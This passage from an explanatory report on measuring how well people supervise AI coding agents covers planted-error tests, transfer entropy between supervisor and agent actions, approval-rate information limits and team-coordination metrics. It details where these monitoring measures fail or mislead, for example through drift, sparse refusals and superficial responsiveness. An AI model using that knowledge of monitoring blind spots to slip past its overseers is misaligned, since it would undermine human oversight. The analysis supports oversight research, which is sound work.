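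These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Detecting a change takes even more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a supervisor's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, a tester needs about 90 before the change and 90 after it.

Airport data lead to similar numbers. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projected threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because by then most screeners scored near the top and were harder to tell apart. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before the score has consequences for anyone. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 threats per screener.

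The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a supervisor who answers 100 prompts a day would see about three planted errors daily and reach 100 in seven working weeks. At one planted error a week, reaching 100 would take nearly two years, and the agent would probably have changed several times by then. Pooling results across supervisors is faster. If twenty supervisors each see five errors, their combined results give a reasonable estimate for the team but don't show which of them needs help. Anthropic's experiment is an extreme case, with a precise result for the group that is nearly useless for judging any one tester.

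Pooling also makes the scores harder to misuse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that people may aim for a good score instead of the measure's purpose. A supervisor whose pay depended on the number of hits could score more of them by refusing more requests.

### Recognising an error and expecting it

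A supervisor can reject a planted command to delete the backups just by knowing what the command does, even if they have never seen this agent before. Catching the error is therefore weak evidence that they understand the agent, though missing an obvious one is good evidence that they weren't paying attention. A supervisor with a good working model might even catch fewer planted errors. If they correctly believe that the agent never touches the backups, they have less reason to read its commands closely, and so may miss a planted command that the agent didn't propose.

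Testers can plant errors that depend more on context. For example, publishing code is routine in many projects but wrong if the user asked to keep the work private, so a supervisor has to know the task to catch it. But supervisors still see the action before answering, and they have to anticipate it only in a prediction probe. A permission prompt also stops the agent and shows them the bad action. Under automatic approval, supervisors have to notice it among everything else on the screen, perhaps with only seconds to act.

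Planted errors also cover only the failures that someone has imagined. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that, in a working agent system, automated checks based on past incidents blocked 87% of repeats but prevented none of the failures in advance. A newer automated observer recognised none of the four incidents that its developers had held back to test it. In an earlier study of the same system, people looking at what a user would see had caught about 70% of incidents. Planted errors drawn from past incidents would likewise leave out the unfamiliar failures that people are most useful for catching.

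People may also miss more when they don't know exactly what to look for. *How did I miss that?* studied in the laboratory the kind of abnormality that radiologists miss while looking for something else. In one experiment, participants searched for specific objects and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, participants missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. A supervisor who has learned a list of forbidden commands might similarly catch most planted examples of them but miss an action that is harmful in a way nobody listed.

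Half of the prohibited items that Sterchi and colleagues used were familiar from the officers' training, and half were new. Testers working with agents could likewise keep some kinds of error out of all training and report the results for those errors separately. They could also ask people from outside the team to write errors, although those people can plant only the failures they think of.

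## Measuring information passing between supervisor and agent

Information measures use the ordinary record of a session to calculate how much the agent's actions help predict the supervisor's, and vice versa. Unlike planted errors, they do not require anyone to imagine possible failures in advance. If the agent's actions do not help predict what the supervisor does next, the supervisor may have stopped responding to the agent. When prediction fails in the other direction, the supervisor's input may not be having any effect.

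No study seems to have checked these measures against supervisors' predictions of an AI agent, so using them to judge whether a supervisor has a working model is inference. Researchers have tried them on robots, surgical teams and simulated agents, and that work shows how to calculate them and how easily they can mislead.

### Two streams of actions

Suppose each of an agent's steps is either routine or risky, and after each step the supervisor either opens the log or doesn't. Mutual information would measure how closely the two are associated, but it can't show whether the supervisor is responding to the agent or following a pattern that happens to match the agent's. If the agent alternates strictly between editing and testing, and the supervisor opens the log on every second step out of habit, the two sequences share 1 bit of mutual information per step even if the supervisor never reads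 the log.

Transfer entropy, introduced by the physicist Thomas Schreiber, deals with this by leaving out whatever the supervisor's own past already predicts:

T(agent → supervisor) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ)

Here X is the supervisor's stream, Y is the agent's, and t numbers the steps. The first term is the uncertainty about the supervisor's next action given only the supervisor's last action. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the agent's last step as well. In the alternating example, the supervisor's last action determines the next one, so both terms and the transfer are zero.

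The table below shows how a supervisor who does respond to the agent might behave. The figures are invented, and the agent takes a risky step half the time, at random.

| Supervisor's last action | Agent's last step | Chance the supervisor opens the log next | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't open the log | Routine | 10% | 0.469 |
| Didn't open the log | Risky | 70% | 0.881 |
| Opened the log | Routine | 30% | 0.881 |
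| Opened the log | Risky | 90% | 0.469 |

The four situations occur equally often, so the average uncertainty is 0.675 bits. Someone who couldn't see the agent's steps would put the chance at 40% after a step on which the supervisor left the log alone and at 60% after one on which they opened it. Either way, that leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. The transfer is the difference:

T(agent → supervisor) = 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.30 bits per step

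Swapping X and Y in the formula gives the transfer from supervisor to agent. In this example it is zero, because the agent picks its steps at random whatever the supervisor does.

### What each direction can show

Transfer from agent to supervisor indicates that the supervisor's behaviour depends on the agent's, or on something correlated with it, but what the supervisor responds to may be superficial. For example, a supervisor who opens the log whenever a command is longer than one line would produce transfer without understanding any of the commands.

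The software can also create transfer by itself. Supervisors can answer a permission prompt only when one appears, so in a record of every step, the agent's requests will predict the supervisor's answers very well, even if the supervisor always clicks "approve". The calculation should therefore cover only moments when the supervisor had a choice. The same problem arises in the other direction, because a refused command doesn't run, so a refusal is bound to predict what happens next. What the agent tries after the refusal is more informative.

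Transfer from supervisor to agent is meant to measure whether the supervisor's input changes the agent's course. Suppose the supervisor sends a correction on one step in ten, and the agent changes its approach 90% of the time after a correction and 10% of the time otherwise. If the agent's own past doesn't help predict these changes, the transfer is 0.21 bits per step. If the agent changed its approach 10% of the time whether or not it was corrected, the transfer would be zero.

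If the supervisor corrects the same agent on only one step in a hundred, the transfer falls to 0.02 bits, even though each correction works as well as before, because transfer entropy is an average over all steps. A low figure may therefore mean that the agent ignores its supervisor or that the supervisor rarely needs to say anything. To tell which, a tester can restore the agent to a saved state, as when estimating the best possible prediction score, and run it repeatedly with and without the supervisor's message. This also tests whether the message causes a change in the agent's behaviour, which transfer entropy can't establish because it only measures a pattern in the record.

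### How much an approval can carry

Neither stream can supply or receive more information than it contains. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as:

T(Y → X) ≤ min{H(Xₜ₊₁), H(Yₜ)}

This makes it possible to calculate a ceiling from an approval rate alone. For the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve and the 39% of plans they reject, as Anthropic reported, the entropy of each answer is:

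Permission prompts: −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 = 0.19 bits

Plans: −0.61 log₂ 0.61 − 0.39 log₂ 0.39 = 0.96 bits

A yes-or-no answer to a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits of information about what the agent asked to do, while an answer to a plan may carry five times as much.

These figures are upper limits and are not evidence of carelessness. A supervisor who refuses exactly the 3% of commands that are dangerous reaches the upper limit of 0.19 bits, while one who refuses 3% at random transfers no information.

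The ceiling applies to the average user, and individuals may exceed it. Someone who refuses one prompt in five could convey up to 0.72 bits per answer. The ceiling is also a limit per answer, and people answer far more prompts than plans. In a session with 50 prompts and one plan, the prompts could carry up to 9.7 bits in total. Finally, the ceiling covers only the yes or no. A user who refuses a command and types "use the test database instead" gives the agent much more information than the refusal alone.

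Near-constant behaviour can hide responsiveness in any system. Some of the simulated agents that Papadopoulos and Psannis studied had evolved to take almost the same action every time. Their actions had only 0.030 bits of entropy, so the mutual information between their observations and actions had to be close to zero. Papadopoulos and Psannis advise reporting each stream's entropy next to any such result. For a supervisor, a transfer of 0.15 bits would be close to the maximum on permission prompts but low on plans.

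### Coding the record

As with prediction probes, someone first has to decide what counts as an action. The agent's actions might be divided into reading, editing, running tests, running other commands and asking a question, and the supervisor's into doing nothing, opening the log, approving, refusing and sending a message. Coarse categories can hide the response that matters. For example, a supervisor who looks closely only at deletions will appear unresponsive if deletions are grouped with other commands. Dividing actions too finely, however, leaves too few examples in each category.

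The length of history matters for the same reason. The formula above looks back one step, so it will miss the supervisor's reaction if that usually comes three steps later. It may also report too much transfer if the supervisor has a habit that spans several steps, since one step of the supervisor's own past won't fully account for the habit. But longer histories quickly become unmanageable. With two kinds of action on each side and one step of history, there are eight combinations to count. With five kinds of action there are 125, and looking back two steps raises this to 3,125, which is more than the number of actions in many sessions.

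Short records also inflate the result. Two unrelated streams will seem slightly related in any finite sample, just as two people tossing coins will sometimes agree more than half the time. Because the usual estimate of transfer entropy can't go below zero, these accidents push it upwards and don't cancel out. With one step of history, the average false transfer is roughly:

a(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

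Here a is the number of kinds of supervisor action, b is the number of kinds of agent action and N is the number of steps. With two kinds of action each and 100 steps, the error is 0.014 bits. With five kinds each, it is still about 0.06 bits after 1,000 steps, nearly a third of the ceiling for permission prompts. Statistical corrections remove part of this error but can't supply missing examples. A supervisor who approves 97% of prompts refuses about three in a hundred, and three refusals are too few to work out why that person refuses.

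Even an accurate measurement from one session may not describe the supervisor in general. Papadopoulos and Psannis ran the same learning agent in the same game 100 times, changing only the random starting conditions, and found that the mutual information between its observations and actions ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits. They conclude that a value from one run describes that run, not the method that produced it. People supervising different tasks on different days are probably no more consistent.

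### Shuffled records, and why drift breaks them

The standard way to tell real transfer from chance is to compare the record with shuffled versions. The analyst puts the agent's steps in random order, leaves the supervisor's actions alone, and recalculates the transfer. Shuffling breaks any link between the two, so any transfer still measured is accidental. After 200 shuffles, the analyst calls the original transfer significant if no more than nine shuffled versions show at least as much transfer. If there were no real transfer, this would happen about 5% of the time.

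Shuffling relies on both parties behaving in much the same way throughout a session, which they rarely do. For example, an agent might spend most of the first half reading files and most of the second half editing them, while the supervisor tires and opens the log less and less, whatever the agent is doing.

| | First half | Second half | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps on which the agent reads | 80% | 20% | 50% |
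| Supervisor opens the log after a reading step | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Supervisor opens the log after an editing step | 80% | 20% | 32% |

Within each half of the session, the agent's steps have no effect on the supervisor. Over the whole session, the supervisor seems to open the log twice as often after the agent reads as after it edits, and the transfer entropy is 0.05 bits. Shuffling the whole session destroys this pattern, so in a long enough record the pattern will be statistically significant when compared with the shuffled data. An organisation might then conclude that a tired supervisor was responding selectively to the agent.

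Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how serious this is, using simulated agents that learn by trial and error. These agents act almost at random at first and gradually settle down, so their behaviour drifts. They played two games for 12,000 rounds, a social dilemma and a race that required coordination. For each game, the researchers then tested 2,000 pairs of agents taken from separate runs. The paired agents could not have influenced each other, so every significant result was a false alarm.

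| Method | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole record | 100% | 99.95% |
| Slide one stream along in time instead of shuffling it | 100% | 98.2% |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.5% |

Behaviour changes little inside a block, so shuffling within blocks keeps the drift and removes only the step-by-step link between supervisor and agent. In the invented session above, shuffling each half separately would show that the 0.05 bits came from the drift.

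Two obvious fixes for false transfer failed. Having the agents settle down at different speeds made no difference, because drifting streams produce false transfer even when they don't drift together. Ignoring small values also failed, because the typical false transfer, 0.012 bits, was larger than some genuine transfers. Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same false alarms without learning agents, using simulated coin tosses in which the chance of heads changed over time.

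Even the better methods raised false alarms. With four learners in the social dilemma instead of one, the false-alarm rate was 9.8% for shuffling within blocks and 8.2% for dropping the early rounds. When behaviour changed fast enough to shift within a block, block shuffling's false-alarm rate rose from 6.5% to 31.75%. Block shuffling can also miss real influence that builds up slowly, because it treats slow changes as drift. All the methods missed weak links even with thousands of rounds, so Papadopoulos and Psannis warn that finding no transfer is not evidence of independence.

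The behaviour of supervisors and agents can drift for many reasons. Agents move from exploring to editing to testing, and people get tired or learn. Approval settings can also change mid-session. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then starts answering prompts just after the agent has tried actions that the check flagged as dangerous, so both streams change at once.

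The remedy also needs far more data than a session provides. The simulation used blocks of 375 rounds. If an organisation split a session with 100 permission prompts into four blocks, each would contain fewer than one refusal on average. A more practical comparison would pair a supervisor's actions in one session with an agent's steps at the same stage of a different session. Both would follow the usual course of a session, but the supervisor couldn't have been responding to those steps.

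### What researchers have measured

The closest thing to a measurement of transfer entropy between a person and an agent comes from robotics. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined which of a robot's movements affected how close people stood to it. Six participants chatted with an operator whose face appeared on a tablet mounted on a wheeled robot. The operator drove the robot forwards and backwards and turned it on the spot. Eight sessions gave about 15 minutes of data.

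A small neural network predicted the distance between the robot and the person a tenth of a second ahead, using the previous two seconds of distances and robot movements. It then made the same prediction without the movements from the first one and a half seconds. The increase in uncertainty was the transfer entropy at that moment. Both predictions included the last half-second of movements, because a robot that rolls forward reduces the distance even if the person stands still. Refusing a command similarly has the direct effect of stopping it from running.

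Transfer peaked when the robot finished moving forward and when it started moving back. People tended to step away once the robot had stopped approaching, and to follow as soon as it retreated. Turning made little difference. The method is attractive for supervision because it gives a value for each moment, so it could in principle identify which of the agent's actions a supervisor responds to. But the study was tiny and reported no comparison with shuffled data, and a person was driving the robot. The operator may have moved the robot in response to the participant, or both people may have been reacting to the conversation.

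*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2026) uses transfer entropy as a training target. In its scenario, a person and a robot meet in a narrow corridor and have to work out who goes which way. The robot's reward combined success at its own task with the transfer entropy from the other party's past actions to the robot's current one. Rewarding transfer made the robot respond more to the person, which was meant to make its intentions easier to read. In trials with physical robots, people collaborated better with a robot trained this way, but did worse when competing with it.

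This is evidence that transfer towards a machine can matter to the person working with it, but weaker evidence that high transfer is good in itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that raising transfer makes the robot's actions more predictable to someone who takes the other party into account and less predictable to someone who doesn't. An agent trained for high transfer could therefore become erratic whenever its supervisor was silent. People in a corridor also always have a position that the robot can respond to, whereas a supervisor may say nothing for an hour.

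The largest claim for measuring teams in this way comes from surgery. Ronca, Castagneto Gissey and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual information-based teamwork evaluation in real-world environments*, recorded brain activity from eight surgical teams during real hernia repairs. Each team had a surgeon, two assistants and a nurse, and four of the teams had an expert surgeon while the other four had a novice. From electrodes on the scalp, the researchers estimated each person's mental workload and whether they were inclined to approach or withdraw. They then calculated how much information the team members' readings shared over 90-second windows:

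I(X₁, …, Xₘ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ)

If everyone's readings vary independently, their individual uncertainties add up to the uncertainty of all the readings combined, and the result is zero. The result increases as the readings become more dependent on each other.

Teams with an expert surgeon scored higher than those with a novice. The scores had a correlation of 0.63 with performance, which combined operating time, materials used and ratings by patients, and 0.69 with a composite of workload and emotion ratings. Workload and emotion ratings did not distinguish expert teams from novice ones. In the novice teams, the first assistant was the experienced member, and the strongest link was between that assistant and the nurse.

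To check the method, Ronca and colleagues built fake teams from people who had taken part in different operations, and compared their readings at the same point in the procedure. The fake teams scored close to zero. This is a better control than shuffling because it keeps the usual course of an operation, but it doesn't rule out the effects of events in a particular operation. If a patient starts bleeding, everyone's workload rises at once, whether or not they are working well together. The measure also can't show who was responding to whom. The study had only four teams of each kind, and the headset's manufacturer is among the researchers' affiliations, so the result needs repeating, preferably by people with no connection to the company.

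Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose monitoring an agent continuously by how well it and its surroundings predict each other. They call the measure bi-predictability:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the situation before the agent acts, A is its action and S′ is the situation afterwards. P is the information that S and A give about S′, as a share of all the uncertainty involved. It can't exceed one half. Hafez and colleagues also separately track how uncertain S′ remains when S and A are known, and how uncertain S and A remain when only S′ is known.

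They first tried the measure on a simulated double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which takes no actions of its own. P was about 0.47, close to its limit. They then tested simulated running robots that had finished training, for which P was normally about 0.33. In 168 trials, they disturbed the robot or its surroundings, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. An alarm based on P and the related measures detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while one based on the robot's reward detected 44.0%. The new alarm was also faster, with a median delay of 42 time windows against 184. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the new alarm went off if any one of four signals moved, which also gave it four chances of a false alarm, while the reward alarm used a single signal. P alone took 74 windows, which was still faster than the reward alarm.

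The last test is closer to supervision. A small language model held conversations with three larger ones, for a total of 4,574 turns. Hafez and colleagues treated the conversation so far as S, the small model's reply as A and the larger model's next message as S′, and calculated all the measures from word counts. The measures detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark that the researchers inserted. However, P correlated with another language model's ratings of quality in only 15 of the 34 test conditions, compared with 29 for a measure of how similar the messages were. P seems to be much better at detecting that a conversation has changed than at showing whether it still makes sense.

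None of these tests involved a human supervisor. If one did, S′ would presumably be the supervisor's response, and the limited information in approvals would cap P. For example, if an agent chooses among four equally likely actions (2 bits) and the supervisor approves 97% of them (0.19 bits), P can't exceed 0.19 / (2 + 0.19), or about 0.09, however good the supervisor's judgement is. P might also fall only because the agent had started asking for a wider range of harmless things. A sudden change in P could still be a useful reason to look at a session, as long as nobody uses it to score the supervisor.

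### Does low transfer mean a lost model?

A supervisor will show little transfer from the agent if they have lost a working model of it and approve everything, but also if they understand it perfectly and see nothing that calls for action. For example, a developer who has agreed a detailed plan with an agent, and knows it will run the tests after each change, can let it work for an hour without touching the keyboard. A recording of that hour would miss most of the developer's influence, which came before it began.

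Information transfer may even fall as a working model improves, because supervisors who know an agent need to look things up less often. If they start checking the log at regular intervals instead of after unfamiliar commands, their own past behaviour predicts what they do next, and the agent's steps add little to that prediction.

An experiment suggests that people can coordinate well with little information passing between them, although it did not measure transfer. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a game in which 96 people played in pairs, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a car, and both had to cross the same junction. In the best-coordinated of the 3,456 rounds, one player kept a constant speed and let the other accelerate through, and a model could predict early who would cross first. In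 the collisions, the outcome stayed uncertain until late. If a player never changes speed, their actions have no entropy, so the transfer to and from that player is zero. The scoring partly explains this pattern, because players lost points for changing speed and Yang and colleagues judged coordination by points. However, supervisors face a similar incentive, because every interruption takes up their time.

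High transfer can be misleading as well. Suppose a company's test server goes down. The agent reruns its tests, and a few seconds later the supervisor, who has had an email about the server, opens the log. If this happens regularly, the agent's reruns will predict the supervisor's actions even though the supervisor is responding to the emails. The simulated social dilemma contained a similar case. Two learning agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, never what any particular player had done. Papadopoulos and Psannis nevertheless measured about 0.1 bits of transfer in each direction, all of it by way of that shared total. If the record includes the outside event, here the state of the server, the analyst can add it to what is already known in both terms of the formula:

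T(agent → supervisor | Z) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Zₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ, Zₜ)

Z stands for the outside event. Z doesn't help with causes that nobody recorded, such as a colleague saying aloud that the server is down.

A positive result that survives all these checks is more useful than a low one. It shows that the supervisor's responses vary with what the agent does, so the supervisor isn't automatically approving everything. A low result could mean that the supervisor was inattentive, had nothing to respond to, or acted too rarely to show whether their responses vary with the agent's behaviour.

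To validate the measure, researchers would need sessions in which they know independently how well each supervisor understands the agent. They could compare supervisors who have long experience of the agent with newcomers who are equally skilled at the task. Both groups would answer occasional prediction probes, and only some sessions would contain problems that called for a response. Transfer would be worth calculating if it helped to identify the supervisors who predicted badly, after controlling for how often they approved and how many problems they met. If it separated the two groups only in sessions with problems, sessions without problems could not be used to assess a supervisor's understanding, however long they were.

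## Coordination measures from human teams

Silence is ambiguous in human teams too. A surgeon and a nurse who say little during an operation may each know what the other needs, or they may have stopped keeping each other informed. Team researchers therefore look at the purpose of each message, the order in which people speak, and how the team copes when something goes wrong. Some have tried these measures on teams with an artificial pilot in a flight simulator. None of those teams included an agent built on a language model, so applying the measures to people who supervise such agents is mostly extrapolation.

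### Shared knowledge or interaction

One theory is that teams work well when their members have shared mental models, meaning similar or compatible knowledge. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes these models as covering the equipment, the task, the other members' strengths and weaknesses, and how the team interacts. Researchers measure them by questioning the members separately and comparing their answers. With a coding agent, a researcher could ask the supervisor and the agent which of ten planned steps need confirmation. If their answers match on eight steps, the overlap is 80%.

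The other theory, interactive team cognition, holds that a team's thinking takes place in the interaction between its members. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, argue that interaction produces patterns that nobody could find by adding up what each member knows. They describe an experiment in which people who were expert at tying shoelaces worked in pairs to tie one, each using one hand. The pairs needed about 20 attempts to approach the speed they reached alone. Partners' hands tended to move in step, and the pairs whose hands did so most were slower. On this theory, a researcher should record the team at work, ideally while something disturbs it.

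There is evidence for both theories. In *A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition* (2023), Van Eijndhoven, Wiltshire and colleagues accept that measures of knowledge predict team performance well, but consider them poorly suited to explaining how interaction contributes to it from moment to moment. A supervisor's working model is a kind of knowledge, so it fits the first theory better, and prediction probes test it more directly than any record of a conversation. The main advantage of interaction measures is that they don't interrupt anyone. They might also identify supervisors who answer questions about the agent correctly but can't use that knowledge during a run.

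### The anticipation ratio

People who understand what information their teammates need can provide it before they ask. The anticipation ratio, which goes back to work by Entin and Serfaty (1999), is the number of messages that give information divided by the number that ask for it.

The aircraft simulator makes a convenient example. Three teammates fly an unmanned aircraft and photograph targets, communicating by text chat. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls speed and altitude, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. A short invented exchange might look like this:

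| Sender | Content of the message | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | The next target and its altitude limits | Gives |
| Photographer | The altitude the camera needs | Gives |
| Pilot | What is the speed limit here? | Asks |
| Navigator | The speed limit | Gives (answer) |
| Pilot | The aircraft has reached the altitude | Gives |
| Photographer | How close must we get to the target? | Asks |
| Navigator | The distance | Gives (answer) |
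| Photographer | The photograph is good | Gives |

Six messages give information and two ask for it, so the ratio is 6 / 2 = 3. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues, 2016) instead divides all messages by the number of requests, which gives 8 / 2 = 4. When every message either gives or asks for information, the second figure is exactly one higher, so researchers need to state which version they use.

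Both versions count answers as giving information, although answering a question doesn't show anticipation. Without the two answers, the ratio falls to 4 / 2 = 2. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody asks anything. Reporting the share of messages that volunteer information, here four out of eight, avoids both problems.

Lyons and colleagues summarise earlier research in which high-performing teams asked fewer questions but received all the information they needed. The ratio alone can't show that a team received that information, because a team whose members have given up asking would also score well.

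### Introducing an obstacle

Coordinated awareness of situation by teams (CAST) tests whether a team notices a problem and deals with it. The tester introduces an obstacle that no member can easily handle alone, such as a fault that removes the next target's details from a photographer's screen. An observer records who notices the obstacle, who tells whom, who acts on the information and whether the team overcomes it.

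A supervisor can refuse a planted error without speaking to anyone, but CAST also tests communication, because the right information has to reach the person who can use it. If the photographer sees the fault but tells nobody, and the team misses the target, evaluators can see from the record where the response failed.

Researchers often record only the outcome. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes experiments in which a team got one point for overcoming an obstacle and none otherwise. A team that shared the right information slightly too late therefore scored the same as one in which nobody had noticed anything.

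### Repeated patterns

Recurrence analysis measures how far a team repeats the same sequences. With a conversation, it works like this:

1. List the speakers in order.
2. Find every pair of positions at which the same person speaks.
3. Count the pairs that belong to a repeated sequence of at least two speakers.
4. Divide that count by the total number of pairs.

The result is called determinism. In each of the sequences below, three people speak twice each.

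| Order of speakers | Pairs | Pairs in a repeated sequence | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A B C | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| A B C C A B | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| A B C B A C | 3 | 0 | 0% |

On a plot of the sequence against itself, each pair is a dot and repeated sequences form diagonal lines. The formula is therefore:

DET = Σ l × P(l), for lines of at least two dots / Σ l × P(l), for all lines

Here l is the length of a line in dots, P(l) is the number of lines of that length, and a single dot counts as a line of length one. The second sequence has one line of two dots and one single dot, so its determinism is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%.

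High determinism indicates a routine, which is efficient as long as the task stays the same. Van Eijndhoven and colleagues applied the method to the heart rates of two four-person teams playing a spaceship game, after an experimenter disabled one player's controls. Determinism ranged from 18% to 96% in the team that completed the level and from 65% to 100% in the team that failed. The first team may have adapted more freely, but the researchers chose one successful and one unsuccessful team to illustrate the method, and they warn against broader conclusions.

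A change in determinism may also come from the task. Simpson, Nalepka and colleagues (2022), in *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, studied ten four-person teams rounding up robots in a virtual desert. Three players worked on the ground while a fourth could see everyone's position on a map. When fog limited what the ground players could see, the same teams' pattern of conversation changed. A supervisor's exchanges with an agent may also change simply because the agent has moved from writing code to fixing a fault.

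### Entropy of team states

Entropy can show how much the combination of team members' activities varies. Stevens and Galloway (2017), in *Are Neurodynamic Organizations A Fundamental Property of Teamwork?*, calculate it from brain activity. Each second, they classify each person's signal as below average, average or above average, so a team of three has 27 possible states. If the team spent equal time in each state, its entropy would be log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. They calculate the entropy over a moving window of 60 or 100 seconds and subtract it from the entropy of the same record in random order. A large difference means the team spent the window in a few states.

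They interpret such periods as reorganisation, in which a surprised team gives up some of its usual variety to work out what to do. Experienced military and healthcare teams reorganised less often and less strongly than junior ones. However, shuffling the record also removes slow drift, as it does with transfer entropy, so gradual tiredness could look like reorganisation.

The same calculation could use a supervisor's and an agent's activities in place of brain signals. In this invented session, the agent asks a series of difficult questions halfway through:

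| Joint state | Before | Window covering the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works, supervisor is elsewhere | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Agent works, supervisor reads the log | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Agent waits, supervisor reads the log | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.16 | 1.52 | 1.16 |

Entropy rises during the change and then returns to its old level, although the supervisor is now doing something quite different. Comparing only the levels before and after would therefore miss the change. Entropy rises during reorganisation here, but it fell when Stevens and Galloway's teams reorganised, so neither a rise nor a fall has a fixed meaning.

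*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* measures entropy in the aircraft simulator for the chat messages, the aircraft, its controls and the system as a whole. Its abstract reports that teams with an artificial pilot reorganised less and overcame fewer obstacles than teams whose pilot was a trained researcher.

### Detecting a breakdown

A team's usual pattern can be used to predict what its members will do next, so that large prediction errors signal a breakdown. Suppose software learns that after a surgeon speaks, the nurse speaks next 80% of the time, the anaesthetist 15% and someone else 5%. The surprise for each outcome is 0.32, 2.74 and 4.32 bits, or 0.88 bits on average. In an emergency the proportions might change to 30%, 30% and 40%. The software, still using the old forecast, would record an average surprise of 2.65 bits. It could raise an alarm if the average stayed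 above, say, 2 bits for several minutes.

Gorman and colleagues describe a real case from a simulated operation, although they detected the change with determinism instead of prediction error. About 1,000 seconds in, a fire broke out in the operating room. Determinism, calculated over a moving window, fell as people's turn-taking became disorganised. The entropy of the team's brain activity fell at about the same time. The talk became less orderly while the brain signals became less varied, so it is again hard to say what a "disorganised" team should look like.

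Everyone in the operating room presumably knew about the fire, so an alarm would have given them no new information. A supervisor needs warning of problems that nobody has noticed, and those may not disrupt the conversation. The example also involves only one team. Gorman and colleagues found that, even in ordinary conversation, a model of which kind of remark follows which left much of the variation unexplained. A prediction-error alarm would therefore have to distinguish breakdowns from considerable normal unpredictability.

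### The aircraft experiments

The aircraft simulator provides the best evidence on what happens to these measures when one teammate is artificial, or when people believe it is. Demir and colleagues summarise three experiments in which participants worked as navigator and photographer while the researchers varied the pilot.

| Experiment | Pilot | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant, known to be human | 10 |
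| 1 | Participant, believed to be artificial | 10 |
| 2 | Artificial pilot | 10 |
| 2 | Participant | 10 |
| 2 | Trained researcher following a coordination script | 10 |
| 3 | Trained researcher imitating an artificial pilot | 20 |

Only ten of the 70 teams therefore worked with a real artificial pilot.

The first experiment varied only what teammates believed about the pilot. Teams that believed the pilot was artificial planned less and were less efficient at getting good photographs, even though they liked the pilot more, reported a lower workload and offered more suggestions. In an earlier, similar comparison, Cooke and Myers (2013, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*) made the preliminary observation that people ignored the supposedly artificial teammate and addressed it tersely. People's beliefs about a machine evidently affect how they talk to it, but the direction of the effect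 is unclear.

The artificial pilot in the second experiment used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. It had limited language skills, and ambiguous messages could make it malfunction. Teams with this pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it, while the all-human teams did the reverse. Teams that volunteered more information tended to perform better and overcome more obstacles. Teams with the artificial pilot performed about as well overall as those with an untrained human pilot, though they were less efficient at photographing targets.

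The teams with the scripted pilot did best, which complicates the case for the anticipation ratio. The script had the pilot ask questions at suitable moments so that the others would share information in time. Each question immediately lowered the ratio, yet the teams benefited. A supervisor whose agent asks well-timed questions may likewise be better informed than one whose agent never asks.

Demir and colleagues describe the teams with the artificial pilot as rigid, those with the untrained pilot as unstable, and those with the scripted pilot as "metastable", meaning neither too rigid nor too flexible. They conclude that a moderate amount of stability works best. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) offers some support. Across its 34 four-person teams, moderate adaptation tended to go with the best performance, but the effect was marginal. In the aircraft experiment,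 the metastable teams also had a specially trained pilot, so their success may have had little to do with their stability.

The determinism figures, which come from example teams, don't suggest a safe range either:

| Example team | Determinism |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1, pilot known to be human | 46% |
| Experiment 1, pilot believed to be artificial | 77.6% |
| Experiment 2, artificial pilot | 52% |
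| Experiment 2, untrained human pilot | 34% |
| Experiment 2, scripted pilot | 47% |
| Experiment 3, high-performing team | 48% |
| Experiment 3, low-performing team | 54% |

The two teams with ordinary human pilots scored 46% and 34%, a larger gap than between the good and bad teams in the third experiment. Demir and colleagues also call the high-performing team in that experiment the more rigid one, although its determinism was lower. For these figures, they recorded only whether each person sent a message in each minute, so minutes when nobody wrote count as a repeated pattern. In the example with the artificial pilot, high determinism tended to coincide with these silences.

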